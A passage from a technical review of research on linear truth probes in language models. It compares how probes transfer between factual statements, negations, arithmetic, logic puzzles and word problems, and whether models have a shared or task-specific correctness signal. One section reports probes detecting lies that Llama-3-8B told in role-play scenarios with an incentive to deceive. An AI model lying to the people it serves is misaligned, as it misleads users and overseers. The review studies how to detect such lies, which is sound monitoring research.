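| Difference of means | 92.2 ± 0.4 | 90.5 ± 1.5 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 ± 0.7 | 79 ± 8 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8 ± 6.4 | 73 ± 12 |

The two-score classifier did better than logistic regression and contrast-consistent search on conjunctions and disjunctions. Its accuracy on German statements was only a few points lower than on English ones. The German test used only 50 translated statements from each plain dataset and their negations, but it shows that the direction isn't tied to English wording.

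For the lies, Bürger and colleagues used 26 role-play scenarios from earlier research. In one, a buyer asks about pests, and the estate agent knows about hidden termites but badly needs a sale. Each scenario also has a version with no incentive to lie. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote four replies to each version, 208 in all, and Bürger sorted them by hand. He counted 49 clear lies, 55 clearly truthful replies and 41 ambiguous ones, and set the other 63 aside.

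The 94 per cent covers only the 104 clear cases. The classifier's accuracy was 85 per cent on ambiguous truthful replies and 59 per cent on ambiguous lies, which brings the figure for all 145 replies to about 88 per cent. A probe could also succeed here by detecting the incentive to lie rather than the lie. Bürger and colleagues tested this on honest replies given despite such an incentive, and the classifier's accuracy was 82 per cent, but they advise caution because there were only six of these replies. The prompt also states the relevant fact, such as the termites, so the test is more about whether replies contradict the prompt than whether claims about the world are true.

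Most of the classifier's errors came from the cutoff. The clear lies and the truthful replies separated almost perfectly along $t_G$, with an AUROC of about 1.00, compared with about 0.86 along the logistic regression direction. The cutoff also caused errors when cities were the unseen topic. The AUROC was 1.0, but the classifier labelled about 200 false statements as true, and made no other errors.

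In the table, logistic regression was the best probe on statements similar to its training data but did much worse on the role-play replies. Bürger and colleagues suggest that fitting the direction and the cutoff together harms the direction. The difference-of-means probe comes close to the two-score classifier on both tests, as expected, because its direction is nearly the same as $t_G$ when the training data is balanced.

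### A test from facts to numbers

The training data in *Truth is Universal* contains no arithmetic, logic problems or code. The conjunctions and disjunctions involve a logical rule, but each part is a factual claim. Two further test sets, the model-written claims and factual associations that Marks and Tegmark had used, are also factual.

Bürger and colleagues tested their classifier on formal claims only in an appendix, using Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons. Trained only on factual claims, it correctly labelled 98 per cent of the larger_than claims and 99 per cent of the smaller_than claims. Logistic regression averaged 90 and 92 per cent, but its accuracy varied widely across training samples, with standard deviations of 15 and 11 points.

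True and false number statements also separated along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$. The model apparently treats neither "larger" nor "smaller" as a negation. Bürger and colleagues cite this as a reason to describe the subspace with $t_G$ and $t_P$ instead of separate truth directions for plain and negated statements. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a single direction learned from facts works for both larger_than and smaller_than, whose truth directions had been almost opposite in LLaMA-13B.

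This is good evidence that factual statements and number comparisons share a truth direction in that model. But a probe trained on number comparisons may still fail on factual statements. The classifier learned from six topics, with negations to cancel the polarity feature, so its direction was probably much cleaner than one learned from a single kind of formal claim. A direction for correct recall could also explain the transfer, as it could for Marks and Tegmark's own results on these datasets.

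### How the two directions change with depth

Bürger and colleagues found a similar two-dimensional subspace in five other models, including Gemma-2-27B-Instruct and the base version of Llama-3-8B. They analysed one layer per model, chosen because it separated true and false statements widely. In 2026, Poulis and colleagues repeated the analysis across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained.

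At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 0.38 of this variance and $t_G$ only about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed in the older Llama 3 model, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$, whose share was shrinking. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions.

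Their figures fit the formula for negated statements. The variance along each direction is proportional to its squared length, so $|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$ is negative at layer 7, about zero at layer 12 and positive by layer 16. A probe trained on plain city statements should therefore classify negated ones backwards in early layers, perform at chance around layer 12 and succeed later. Poulis and colleagues found that such probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated cities in layers 4 to 10 and transferred well in the middle layers. Bürger and colleagues had found that a direction trained on plain statements did not separate true negated statements from false ones at layer 12. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar progression across the layers of Llama-2-13B.

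The criticism weakens the claim that truth is two-dimensional but not the claim that a general truth direction exists for factual statements. The equation still describes layer 12 well, where the two shares of 0.33 add up to about the 60 per cent that Bürger and colleagues reported. But $t_P$ looks more like an intermediate result than a second kind of truth signal, and it matters less once the model has combined the fact with the "not". On this reading, a probe for factual claims could use a later layer, where even plain statements give a direction that works on negations.

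Poulis and colleagues report the variance shares only for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the timing may differ in other models. Bürger and colleagues noted that using $t_P$ as well as $t_G$ would make classification much more accurate in Gemma-7B at the layer they had chosen. Their rule for choosing a layer is also unreliable, because Poulis and colleagues found that the separation measure peaks at different layers for different tasks, so the right layer for one kind of claim may be wrong for another.

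### Training on 41 datasets

Bürger and colleagues removed a known confound by adding its opposite to the training data. When the confounds are unknown, researchers can instead train on many different datasets and hope that the confounds cancel out. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, using 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task. The hyperplane in the title is the flat boundary between the claims that a linear probe labels true and those it labels false.

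Each of their examples pairs a prompt with a right or wrong answer, and the probe reads activations at the answer's last token. The wrong answers came from multiple-choice options, altered data, or plausible false answers written by OpenAI's GPT models. Liu and colleagues describe the goal as detecting the model's own errors, but the probed model did not write the answers, so the experiment is closer to a test of whether the probe can tell true statements from false ones.

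They first trained probes only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They then trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task. They tested both sets of probes on eight datasets from the other three kinds: short-answer questions, news summaries and sentence completion. The results below are accuracies for Llama-2-7B-chat.

| Method | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested on TruthfulQA (%) | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested on eight other datasets (%) | Trained on 41 datasets, tested on the eight (%) |
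|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | 82.3 | 54.4 | 69.2 |
| Difference-of-means probe | 77.1 | 50.7 | 70.5 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 79.5 | 56.5 | 77.7 |

The probes lost 26 to 28 points when they moved from TruthfulQA to the eight other datasets, and training on 41 datasets added 15 to 20 points there. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63 to 65 per cent on the same eight. Logistic regression reached 79.1 per cent when the test datasets were added to its training data, so varied training closed about 60 per cent of the gap between 54.4 per cent and that ceiling. Transfer was best in Mistral-7B, where the difference-of-means probe reached 77.1 per cent. In Llama-2-13B-chat, the same kind of probe reached 73.9 per cent, barely above the 72.7 per cent from asking the model.

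Accuracy generally rose with the number of task types, while ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that each dataset's difference-of-means direction is the sum of a shared truth direction and a feature specific to that dataset, which is three times as long as the shared direction and unrelated to the features of other datasets. A probe trained on one dataset then has a cosine of only 0.32 with the shared direction, however many examples it uses. Averaging over $n$ datasets shrinks the unrelated part and raises the cosine to $1/\sqrt{1 + 9/n}$, which is 0.91 for 41 datasets.

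The calculation assumes a shared direction, which Liu and colleagues' results don't fully establish. They trained a preliminary probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7B-chat, which are components that move information between tokens. For each training dataset, they kept the one or two heads whose probes did best. The final probe's input was the joined outputs of all the chosen heads, rather than a single vector from one layer. A linear probe on this input could add up separate signals from different heads, each useful for some tasks. Success on unseen kinds of task makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, but some of the unseen tasks were close to the training tasks. The training data included long-answer versions of two question collections, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and the test data included the short-answer versions.

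Ying and colleagues later found that a probe trained jointly on five types of truth and on deception data also works on all of these domains, but they did not hold any of them out of training.

Only one of Liu and colleagues' 49 datasets is clearly formal. It consists of simple arithmetic questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. Three others ask whether one text follows from another, but they depend on the meaning of everyday sentences rather than on formal rules. The rest cover topics and tasks such as film reviews, news topics, paraphrases, reading comprehension and general knowledge. None of the eight test datasets is formal, and Liu and colleagues never trained on arithmetic alone, so the study doesn't test whether probes trained on formal claims work on factual ones. Arithmetic was also only one of the 41 training datasets, too small a share to show whether it helped or hurt.

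### Eighteen datasets, each tested on the others

The replication Marks commented on is *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a 2024 forum post. Its author trained probes on Llama-2-13B-chat, using a single dataset for each probe and testing it on all the others. The 18 datasets came from three earlier papers. Eight were sets of two-choice questions from Burns and colleagues, five were question-answering sets from a paper on representation engineering (reading and editing a model's activations), and five were adapted from Marks and Tegmark. With eight training methods and ten layers, this came to about 1,500 probes and 25,000 tests.

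The post measures transfer by "recovered accuracy", a probe's accuracy on a test dataset divided by a benchmark taken from the best probe for that dataset. If the best probe gets 90 per cent and a transferred probe gets 72, the recovered accuracy is 80 per cent. In most datasets, the probe only had to score a true answer above a false one, so it didn't need a cutoff between true and false that transfers.

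From layer 13 onwards, 36 per cent of probes recovered more than 80 per cent of the benchmark accuracy on average. Probes from layer 9 or earlier did poorly. The best probe, a difference-of-means probe at layer 21, recovered 92.8 per cent. It was trained on DBpedia, where the task is to say which of two topics a text is about, rather than on arithmetic or plain statements of fact.

Recovered accuracy makes weak probes look better on hard datasets. Guessing between a true and a false answer is right half the time, so a guessing probe recovers 53 per cent of the best probe's accuracy if the best probe is 95 per cent accurate, but 83 per cent if the best probe is only 60 per cent accurate. Reaching the author's 80 per cent threshold therefore doesn't mean that a probe transfers equally well to every dataset.

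The main matrix shows how well probes trained on each dataset did on each of the others. When the author grouped datasets with similar transfer patterns, the groups matched the three source papers. Each paper wrote its prompts differently. For example, the representation-engineering questions end with a request for the probability that the answer is plausible, while Marks and Tegmark's statements stand alone. The grouping suggests that how well a probe transfers depends partly on prompt format, whatever the subject of the claims.

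The only clearly formal dataset among the 18 combines larger_than with smaller_than, and it fell in the same group as cities and Spanish translations. So the matrix doesn't show a split between formal and factual claims, but the similar format of Marks and Tegmark's statements could hide one. In the comments, Marks noted that his datasets transferred much worse than the others in both directions. He guessed that this was because the author had merged each dataset with its opposite. He based this on his own tests on the 13B model, where adding negated statements usually made transfer to plain statements slightly worse. For example, a probe trained on cities alone did better on Spanish translations than one trained on cities and their negations.

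## 2024 and 2025: probes of a model's own answers, where mathematics stands apart

Marks and Tegmark, and later Bürger and colleagues, used ready-made true and false statements. In 2024 and 2025, other researchers had models answer questions, graded the answers and trained probes to predict the grades. These probes therefore measure whether a model's answer is correct rather than whether a given statement is true. The studies also used more mathematics than the earlier work, mainly word problems that take several steps. Two of them found that probes trained on factual questions fail on such problems, and suggested that models have separate correctness signals for separate tasks.

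### Four experiments on a model's own answers

The experiments differ mainly in which token's activation the probe uses. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues used a token from the answer itself. If a model writes a long reply about the capital of Connecticut, for example, their probe uses the activation at "Hartford". They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b on ten datasets and let the models reply at any length. For most datasets, they counted a reply as correct if the right answer came before any wrong one.

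In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) graded the answers of six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They then computed a difference-of-means direction from activations at the last token of the question, recorded before the model began to answer.

Reasoning models write out their working before they give a final answer. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split this working into pieces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find the intermediate answer in each piece and compare it with the known solution. Their probe took the final-layer activation at the end of each piece. They considered both linear probes and small neural networks, and in most cases a linear probe did well enough for them to select it.

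In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) fitted logistic regression to the final-layer activations of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct at the stop token, which marks the end of the reply. Another language model labelled each reply by grading it against a reference answer. They report similar results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Phi 4 Mini, for a layer three-quarters of the way through each model, and for the token before the stop token.

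| Study | Mathematics and logic | Facts | Probe input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues | word problems (Math) | TriviaQA, HotpotQA, Natural Questions, film roles | exact answer |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | one-step sums, GSM8K | TriviaQA, cities, birth years, Olympic medals | end of question |
| Zhang and colleagues | GSM8K, MATH, AIME, KnowLogic | none | end of each piece of working |
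| Azizian and colleagues | GSM8K, SVAMP | TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SimpleQA, SQuAD, BioASQ | end of reply |

Three of the studies use GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. For example, how many clips did Natalia sell in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May? TriviaQA is a large collection of trivia questions.

### Probes that work within mathematics

Probes trained and tested on mathematics do at least as well as probes trained and tested on facts, provided they use the right token. Orgad and colleagues compared probes at several token positions, along with an untrained baseline. The baseline is the lowest logit, or raw output score, among the tokens of the exact answer. The AUROCs below are for the two instruction-tuned models.

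| Method | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Math | Llama 3, TriviaQA | Llama 3, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at end of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at last generated token | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Lowest logit in exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Moving the probe from the question to the answer added 6 to 9 points on trivia and 20 to 23 points on word problems. A plausible reason is that the model's activations on a question often already indicate whether it has learned the fact, but can't indicate whether a calculation is right until most of it is done. The position of the probe therefore matters when comparing the studies. A question-only probe has much less information to use on word problems, and a probe at the end of the reply comes after the point where Orgad and colleagues found the strongest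 signal.

### From trivia to sums and word problems

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues give the clearest numbers for transfer between facts and mathematics. For each model, they trained a direction on TriviaQA, at the layer that worked best on that dataset, and tested it on the other datasets. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Model | TriviaQA | Cities | Medals | One-step sums | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
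| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.58 |

They interpret the GSM8K column as a sign that factual and arithmetic correctness may be distinct directions. But their one-step questions, such as 531 times 955, are arithmetic too, and in every model the trivia direction does better at ranking them than at ranking the Olympic medal questions. In five of the six models, it even ranks them better than unseen trivia. The direction generally does worse on questions that take several steps than on questions a model answers in one go, although in Qwen 2.5 7B it does slightly worse on medals than on GSM8K.

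The GSM8K result is also hard to interpret because even probes trained on GSM8K were only 65 to 67 per cent accurate, compared with 83 to 96 per cent for probes trained and tested on sums. The example answers in the GSM8K prompt contain just a final number, which encourages the models to skip the working, and the models answered only 11 to 44 per cent of the problems correctly. Their activations at the end of the question may hold little information, along any direction, about whether such an answer will be right.

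The choice of layer also accounted for part of the failure on mathematics. In Llama 3.3 70B, the best layer for trivia was layer 76 of 80, where the direction had an AUROC of 0.50 on GSM8K and 0.84 on sums. At layer 32, a direction trained on the same trivia reached 0.63 on GSM8K and 0.98 on sums, though these figures are optimistic because the researchers chose layer 32 by looking at the test results.

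As with the P(IK) predictor, the probe might identify hard sums by the length of the numbers. To test how well wording alone predicts whether the model answers correctly, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained classifiers on text embeddings of TriviaQA questions, produced by a separate OpenAI model. These classifiers had AUROCs of 0.34 to 0.53 on sums, so what they learned from trivia did not help. The probe's transfer from trivia to sums must therefore come from something in the answering model's activations, although that could still be an internal estimate of difficulty.

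A simpler method did better in the largest model. When the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B how confident it was that it could answer each sum, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the direction. In the other five models, the direction beat the best baseline on sums by 16 to 35 points. (The paper's text claims 28 to 39 points, which doesn't match its own table.)

The cutoff failed more often than the ranking. In Ministral 8B, the trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.84 on cities, but its accuracy there was 50 per cent with the cutoff from trivia. In Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC on sums was also 0.84, but the accuracy was 52 per cent.

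All the AUROCs in the table are for transfer from facts to mathematics, but a researcher with machine-made labels needs transfer from mathematics to facts. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained directions on each smaller dataset, including sums, and found that some transferred well and others did not. The directions were mostly orthogonal to each other, except in a few cases such as cities and birth years. Poulis and colleagues later tested written sums against written facts directly, which avoids having to predict an answer the model hasn't written yet.

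### Transfer compared with the model's own logits

Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of their ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Most scores were above 0.5, which could suggest a universal signal, but most of this advantage disappeared when they subtracted the logit baseline's score. The remaining transfer was mainly between tasks that need similar skills. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and film roles, which all depend on recalling facts, and among three sets of common-sense language problems. They concluded that models have many "skill-specific" truthfulness mechanisms, and listed the asymmetric transfer from TriviaQA to Math among the patterns they could not explain.

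Their measure of transfer, the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, makes these results harder to interpret. A reversed probe with an AUROC of 0.2 counts as 0.8, although nobody could tell that it was reversed without labels from the new task. The measure also cannot fall below 0.5, so a useless probe with an AUROC of 0.45 gets 0.55, and a score slightly above 0.5 is very little evidence of transfer.

The comparison with logits has the opposite problem, as it may understate what the probes detect. If a probe and the logit baseline both have an AUROC of 0.75 on a new task, the probe could be duplicating the baseline or using separate information that is equally useful. The difference in AUROC is zero either way. If combining their scores raised the AUROC above 0.75, that would show that the probe adds information. The comparison does show that a transferred probe is rarely worth the effort for someone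 who can already see the model's output probabilities.

### Transfer between mathematics and logic

If models had one signal for calculated answers and another for recalled ones, probes should at least transfer between different kinds of formal problem. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three mathematics collections and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles. GSM8K is the easiest of the mathematics collections, and AIME, which comes from a mathematics competition, is the hardest. The table shows AUROCs and leaves out AIME because its test set has only 30 problems.

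| Model | Logic to GSM8K | Logic to MATH | GSM8K to logic | MATH to logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

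Zhang and colleagues say that their probes do not generalise stably from logic to mathematics, and Azizian and colleagues cite the study as an example of probes failing when the type of reasoning changes. These descriptions fit the 8B model better than the larger ones. A logic-trained probe reached an AUROC on MATH of 0.89 in the 32B Qwen model and 0.87 in the 70B Llama model.

The logic puzzles are hard for any probe, which makes transfer from mathematics to logic look weak. In the 8B model, a probe trained on the puzzles themselves reached only 0.67, four points above the MATH-trained probe's 0.63. (The appendix prints identical in-domain scores for the other models, so the losses it lists for them are unreliable.) Transfer can also fail within mathematics. In QwQ-32B, a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.55 on GSM8K, another set of mathematics problems, but 0.76 on logic. One score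 near chance is therefore weak evidence that two kinds of claim have different correctness signals.

Programming is the other obvious source of machine-made labels. A researcher could ask a model to write functions, run each one against its tests, train a probe on the results and apply it to factual answers. None of these four studies includes programming tasks. The predictor in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* was trained on trivia and tested on Python, not the reverse. Test results would also be imperfect labels, since a program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover.

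### The geometric argument for separate signals

Azizian and colleagues make the most detailed case that correctness signals are separate. They first trained a probe on each of seven datasets and tested it on the other six. Probes transferred among three collections of short factual questions, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA. The biology questions in BioASQ were isolated, as were the two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and SVAMP, which contains simple arithmetic questions.

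BioASQ's isolation makes it hard to use these results to separate formal from factual truth. Its biology questions are factual, yet a probe trained on general factual questions failed on them too. Azizian and colleagues claim more broadly that each task has its own "geometry of truth".

They then compared the directions of the probes. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transfer well, had one above 0.7. Pairs with more similar directions lost less AUROC in transfer, with a correlation of 0.59. They say the differences in direction cause the failures, but cosine similarity accounts for only about 35 per cent of the variation in lost AUROC ($0.59^2 \approx 0.35$). The 21 pairs also come from only seven datasets, each of which appears in six pairs, so they are not independent evidence.

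"Orthogonal" is also a strong word for cosines below 0.5, since a cosine of 0.5 is enough for considerable transfer. If right and wrong answers differ along one direction, noise is equal in all directions, and a task's own probe has an AUROC of 0.85, then a probe at a cosine of 0.5 to it would have an AUROC of about 0.70 on that task. Ying and colleagues' reason for not relying on ordinary cosine similarity applies here too.

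The second piece of geometric evidence comes from sparse probes, which use as few as possible of the 3,584 numbers in each activation. To get them, Azizian and colleagues minimised

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(\theta\cdot h_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_1$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation for answer $i$, $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and $b$ sets the cutoff. The last term sums the absolute values of the weights in $\theta$, which pushes most of them to zero. The sparse probes performed as well as the ordinary ones, and probes for different tasks used mostly different entries of the activation. Most pairs overlapped by less than 15 per cent, but TriviaQA and Natural Questions overlapped by more than 30 per cent.

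Two sparse probes would overlap little if they measured separate signals, but they can also overlap little when they measure the same one. Many of the numbers in an activation vary together. If two of them contain the same information, the penalty leads the probe to keep one and drop the other, and small differences between datasets can determine which.

Azizian and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions and found that they cluster by task, with the difference between right and wrong answers much less visible. This does not show that the direction separating right from wrong answers changes between tasks, because clusters can be far apart and still have parallel truth directions. The distance between clusters also need not lower AUROC, which compares only answers from the same task.

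### Rebuilding one task's direction from the other six

The next experiments tested whether training on several tasks could solve the problem. Azizian and colleagues left out one dataset, trained a probe on the other six and tested it on the one they had left out. Performance dropped substantially on every dataset. They then tried to rebuild the missing task's direction from the other six probes, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_6$, by choosing the weights in

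$$\theta_\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{6}\alpha_i\,\theta_i$$

They chose these weights using labelled answers from the missing task. The rebuilt probe still did worse than one trained on the task from scratch, so the task's best direction lies at least partly outside the span of the other six probes.

A more complicated probe didn't help. Azizian and colleagues built a "mixture of probes" from 16 small neural networks and a layer that chooses which of them to use for each input. When they trained it on six tasks, its AUROC on the seventh was about the same as that of a linear probe trained on the same six. Even when they tuned its settings using results from the seventh task, it did worse than a linear probe trained on that task.

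Training one linear probe on all seven tasks worked much better and nearly matched the seven task-specific probes. Adding up the weights of those seven probes did about as well. Azizian and colleagues take this as further evidence that the directions are orthogonal, because directions that overlap in conflicting ways would interfere when added. But the same result means that one direction can rank right answers above wrong ones in mathematics, biology and trivia.

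### What a cautious cutoff costs

They also tested whether a stricter cutoff could make a poorly transferring probe safe to use. Conformal prediction sets the cutoff from labelled examples so that, on average, at most a chosen share of wrong answers, here 30 per cent, pass as right. The guarantee holds if new answers resemble those examples, but answers from a new task do not. A multi-task version allows for this by using the variation between training tasks. They trained the probes on six tasks and used them on the seventh.

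| Method | Wrong answers accepted, mean | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default cutoff | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Standard conformal prediction | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Multi-task conformal prediction | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

With the default cutoff, the probe accepted 69 per cent or more of the wrong answers in a fifth of cases. Standard conformal prediction met the 30 per cent target on average but missed it badly on some tasks. The multi-task version was usually well below the target but rejected three-quarters of the right answers.

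The table also contains some evidence of a common signal. A probe with no information about the new task would accept right and wrong answers at the same rate, but the default probe accepted, on average, 52 per cent of the right answers and 34 per cent of the wrong ones. The difference could come entirely from the factual datasets, because a probe tested on TriviaQA had Natural Questions and SimpleQA in its training data. The averages therefore don't show that any signal transferred to the mathematics datasets.

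### How a shared direction could produce the same results

A simple mathematical model, extending the calculation for Liu and colleagues' datasets, can test whether these findings require separate signals. Suppose seven tasks share one correctness feature, which is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each task also has its own feature, which is 3 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one, and 0 in the other tasks. In trivia, this feature might be how famous the person in the question is, and in arithmetic, how short the numbers are. Every feature has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.

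A right answer in the first task then has the average activation (1, 3, 0, ...) and one in the second has (1, 0, 3, ...). The cosine between any two tasks' difference-of-means directions is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, far below 0.5. If $\delta$ is the average right answer minus the average wrong one in the test task, a probe with direction $\theta$ has

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

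where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. The table applies the formula to the seventh task.

| Direction | AUROC on the seventh task |
|---|---|
| trained on the seventh task | 1.00 |
| trained on all seven tasks | 0.98 |
| trained on the other six tasks | 0.81 |
| trained on one other task | 0.67 |
| the shared feature alone | 0.92 |

This model reproduces the main pattern that Azizian and colleagues found. The directions are nearly orthogonal, single-task probes transfer poorly, and training on six tasks leaves a large gap on the seventh. Even the best weighting of the six probes doesn't close that gap, because none of them includes the seventh task's own feature. Training on all seven tasks falls slightly short of task-specific training. Yet the model is built so that one direction ranks right answers above wrong ones in every task, with an AUROC of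 0.92.

Without a shared feature, a probe trained on all seven tasks would still score 0.95, but one trained on six would score exactly 0.5 on the seventh. A held-out score well above 0.5 is therefore evidence of something shared, even if a probe trained on the held-out task itself scores much higher. Azizian and colleagues focus on the gap between these two scores, which measures how large the task-specific part is.

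Six training tasks may also be too few. In this model, the direction trained on six tasks has a cosine of 0.63 with the shared feature, compared with 0.91 for one trained on as many datasets as Liu and colleagues used.

### Difficulty, confidence and the form of the answer

The argument for separate signals also assumes that the probes detect correctness rather than difficulty. Hard questions look different in different tasks, so the separate directions might only track difficulty in each task. In that case they would be weak evidence about how the model represents truth.

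Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that their trivia direction behaves like a confidence scale. Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt asked for a specific answer. These questions scored even lower than those the models got wrong. Among the birth years Mistral 7B got right, Charles Darwin's and Albert Einstein's had some of the highest scores, while those of less famous people, such as the actor Jim Carter, had some of the lowest. A birth year for A. A. Milne that was wrong by ten years also scored high.

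The probes in Orgad and colleagues' study also detect uncertainty better than confident error. The researchers asked each model the same trivia question 30 times and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. Probes recognised questions that drew more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 across the four models. For questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67. A truth probe would be most useful for these repeated errors, since a user can spot the others by asking the question again.

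Zhang and colleagues found that a probe could use the first tenth of the text leading up to an intermediate answer to partly predict whether that answer would be right. The predictions improved little until the last tenth. The early predictions cannot come from checking an answer the model has not written yet, so they probably reflect an estimate of how the problem is going. Many pieces of working come from the same problem, so a probe can also do well by separating easy problems from hard ones.

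Difficulty doesn't explain everything, however. Orgad and colleagues also used their probe to choose among the 30 answers to the same question, on TriviaQA, a set of pronoun problems and Math. The question's difficulty cannot favour any one of these answers. Yet the probe's choices were more accurate overall than the model's default answers, with gains of 30 to 40 points on some types of question where the model showed no preference for the right answer. The probe must contain some information about the answer itself. They trained each probe on the task they tested it on, so it is still unknown whether this part of the signal transfers from mathematics to facts.

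The form of the answer can also differ between tasks, with trivia answers often ending in a name and word problems in a number. A probe at the end of the reply reads whatever the model represents about that ending. Probing the exact answer should reduce the effect of any text that follows it. But Orgad and colleagues did this and still found little transfer between unlike tasks, so the choice of token alone cannot explain the failures.

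### What the case for separate signals gets right

The best direction for detecting errors depends on the task. Azizian and colleagues found this in three models, at two layers and two tokens, and Orgad and colleagues found much the same with different models and a different kind of input. Both groups used only models of about eight billion parameters or fewer, and several results suggest that transfer improves with model size. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that directions transferred between more pairs of datasets in their 70B model than in any other model they tested.

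The argument also holds in practice for probes trained on a single formal task. In the small model, the shared feature alone has an AUROC of 0.92, but a direction found with labels from one task has an AUROC of 0.67 on another, and one can't tell from those labels which part of it is shared. A probe trained on GSM8K labels would detect errors on GSM8K well, but these studies give no reason to trust it on biology questions.

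One linear probe handled all seven of Azizian and colleagues' tasks with only a small loss, so the evidence doesn't support their stronger claim that the geometries are "irreconcilable". The results also don't show that the boundary lies between formal and factual claims, since the trivia directions worked on one-step sums, the logic-trained probes worked on mathematics in the larger models, and the biology questions were as isolated as the word problems.

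## 2023 to 2025: explanations for uneven transfer

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers found evidence for four explanations of why truth probes transfer well between some kinds of claim and badly between others. The model may be too weak, the wording may be too unfamiliar, the training text may never have linked truth in one kind of claim to truth in the other, or the model may work out its answers differently for each kind.

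### Weak models

Levinstein and Herrmann had attributed probes' failures on statements with "not" to the probing methods. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute them to the models. For each of the six topics from *Truth is Universal*, they trained probes on the plain statements and tested them on the negated ones. The two sets draw on the same facts and differ only in logical form. They tried a support vector machine (a linear classifier that looks for the widest margin), a difference-of-means probe, logistic regression and a small neural network.

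| Model | Topics where the probes transferred to negations (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

By this count, negation stops mattering only in the 70B instruct model, but the count treats any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. Size alone doesn't explain the ranking, since Llama-3.1-8B does as well as the larger Llama-2-13B, though Marks and Tegmark's probes also transferred better as Llama 2 grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

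The choice of layer may explain some of the failures. Bao and colleagues chose each model's layer using Bürger and colleagues' rule, which gave layer 12 for the base Llama-3.1-8B. Poulis and colleagues' variance shares for the instruct version imply that a probe trained on plain statements is near chance on negations at that layer and improves a few layers later. The 8B model may therefore represent truth consistently, but in later layers than the one Bao and colleagues tested.

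They also checked that the probes were not creating the truth direction themselves. When they replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

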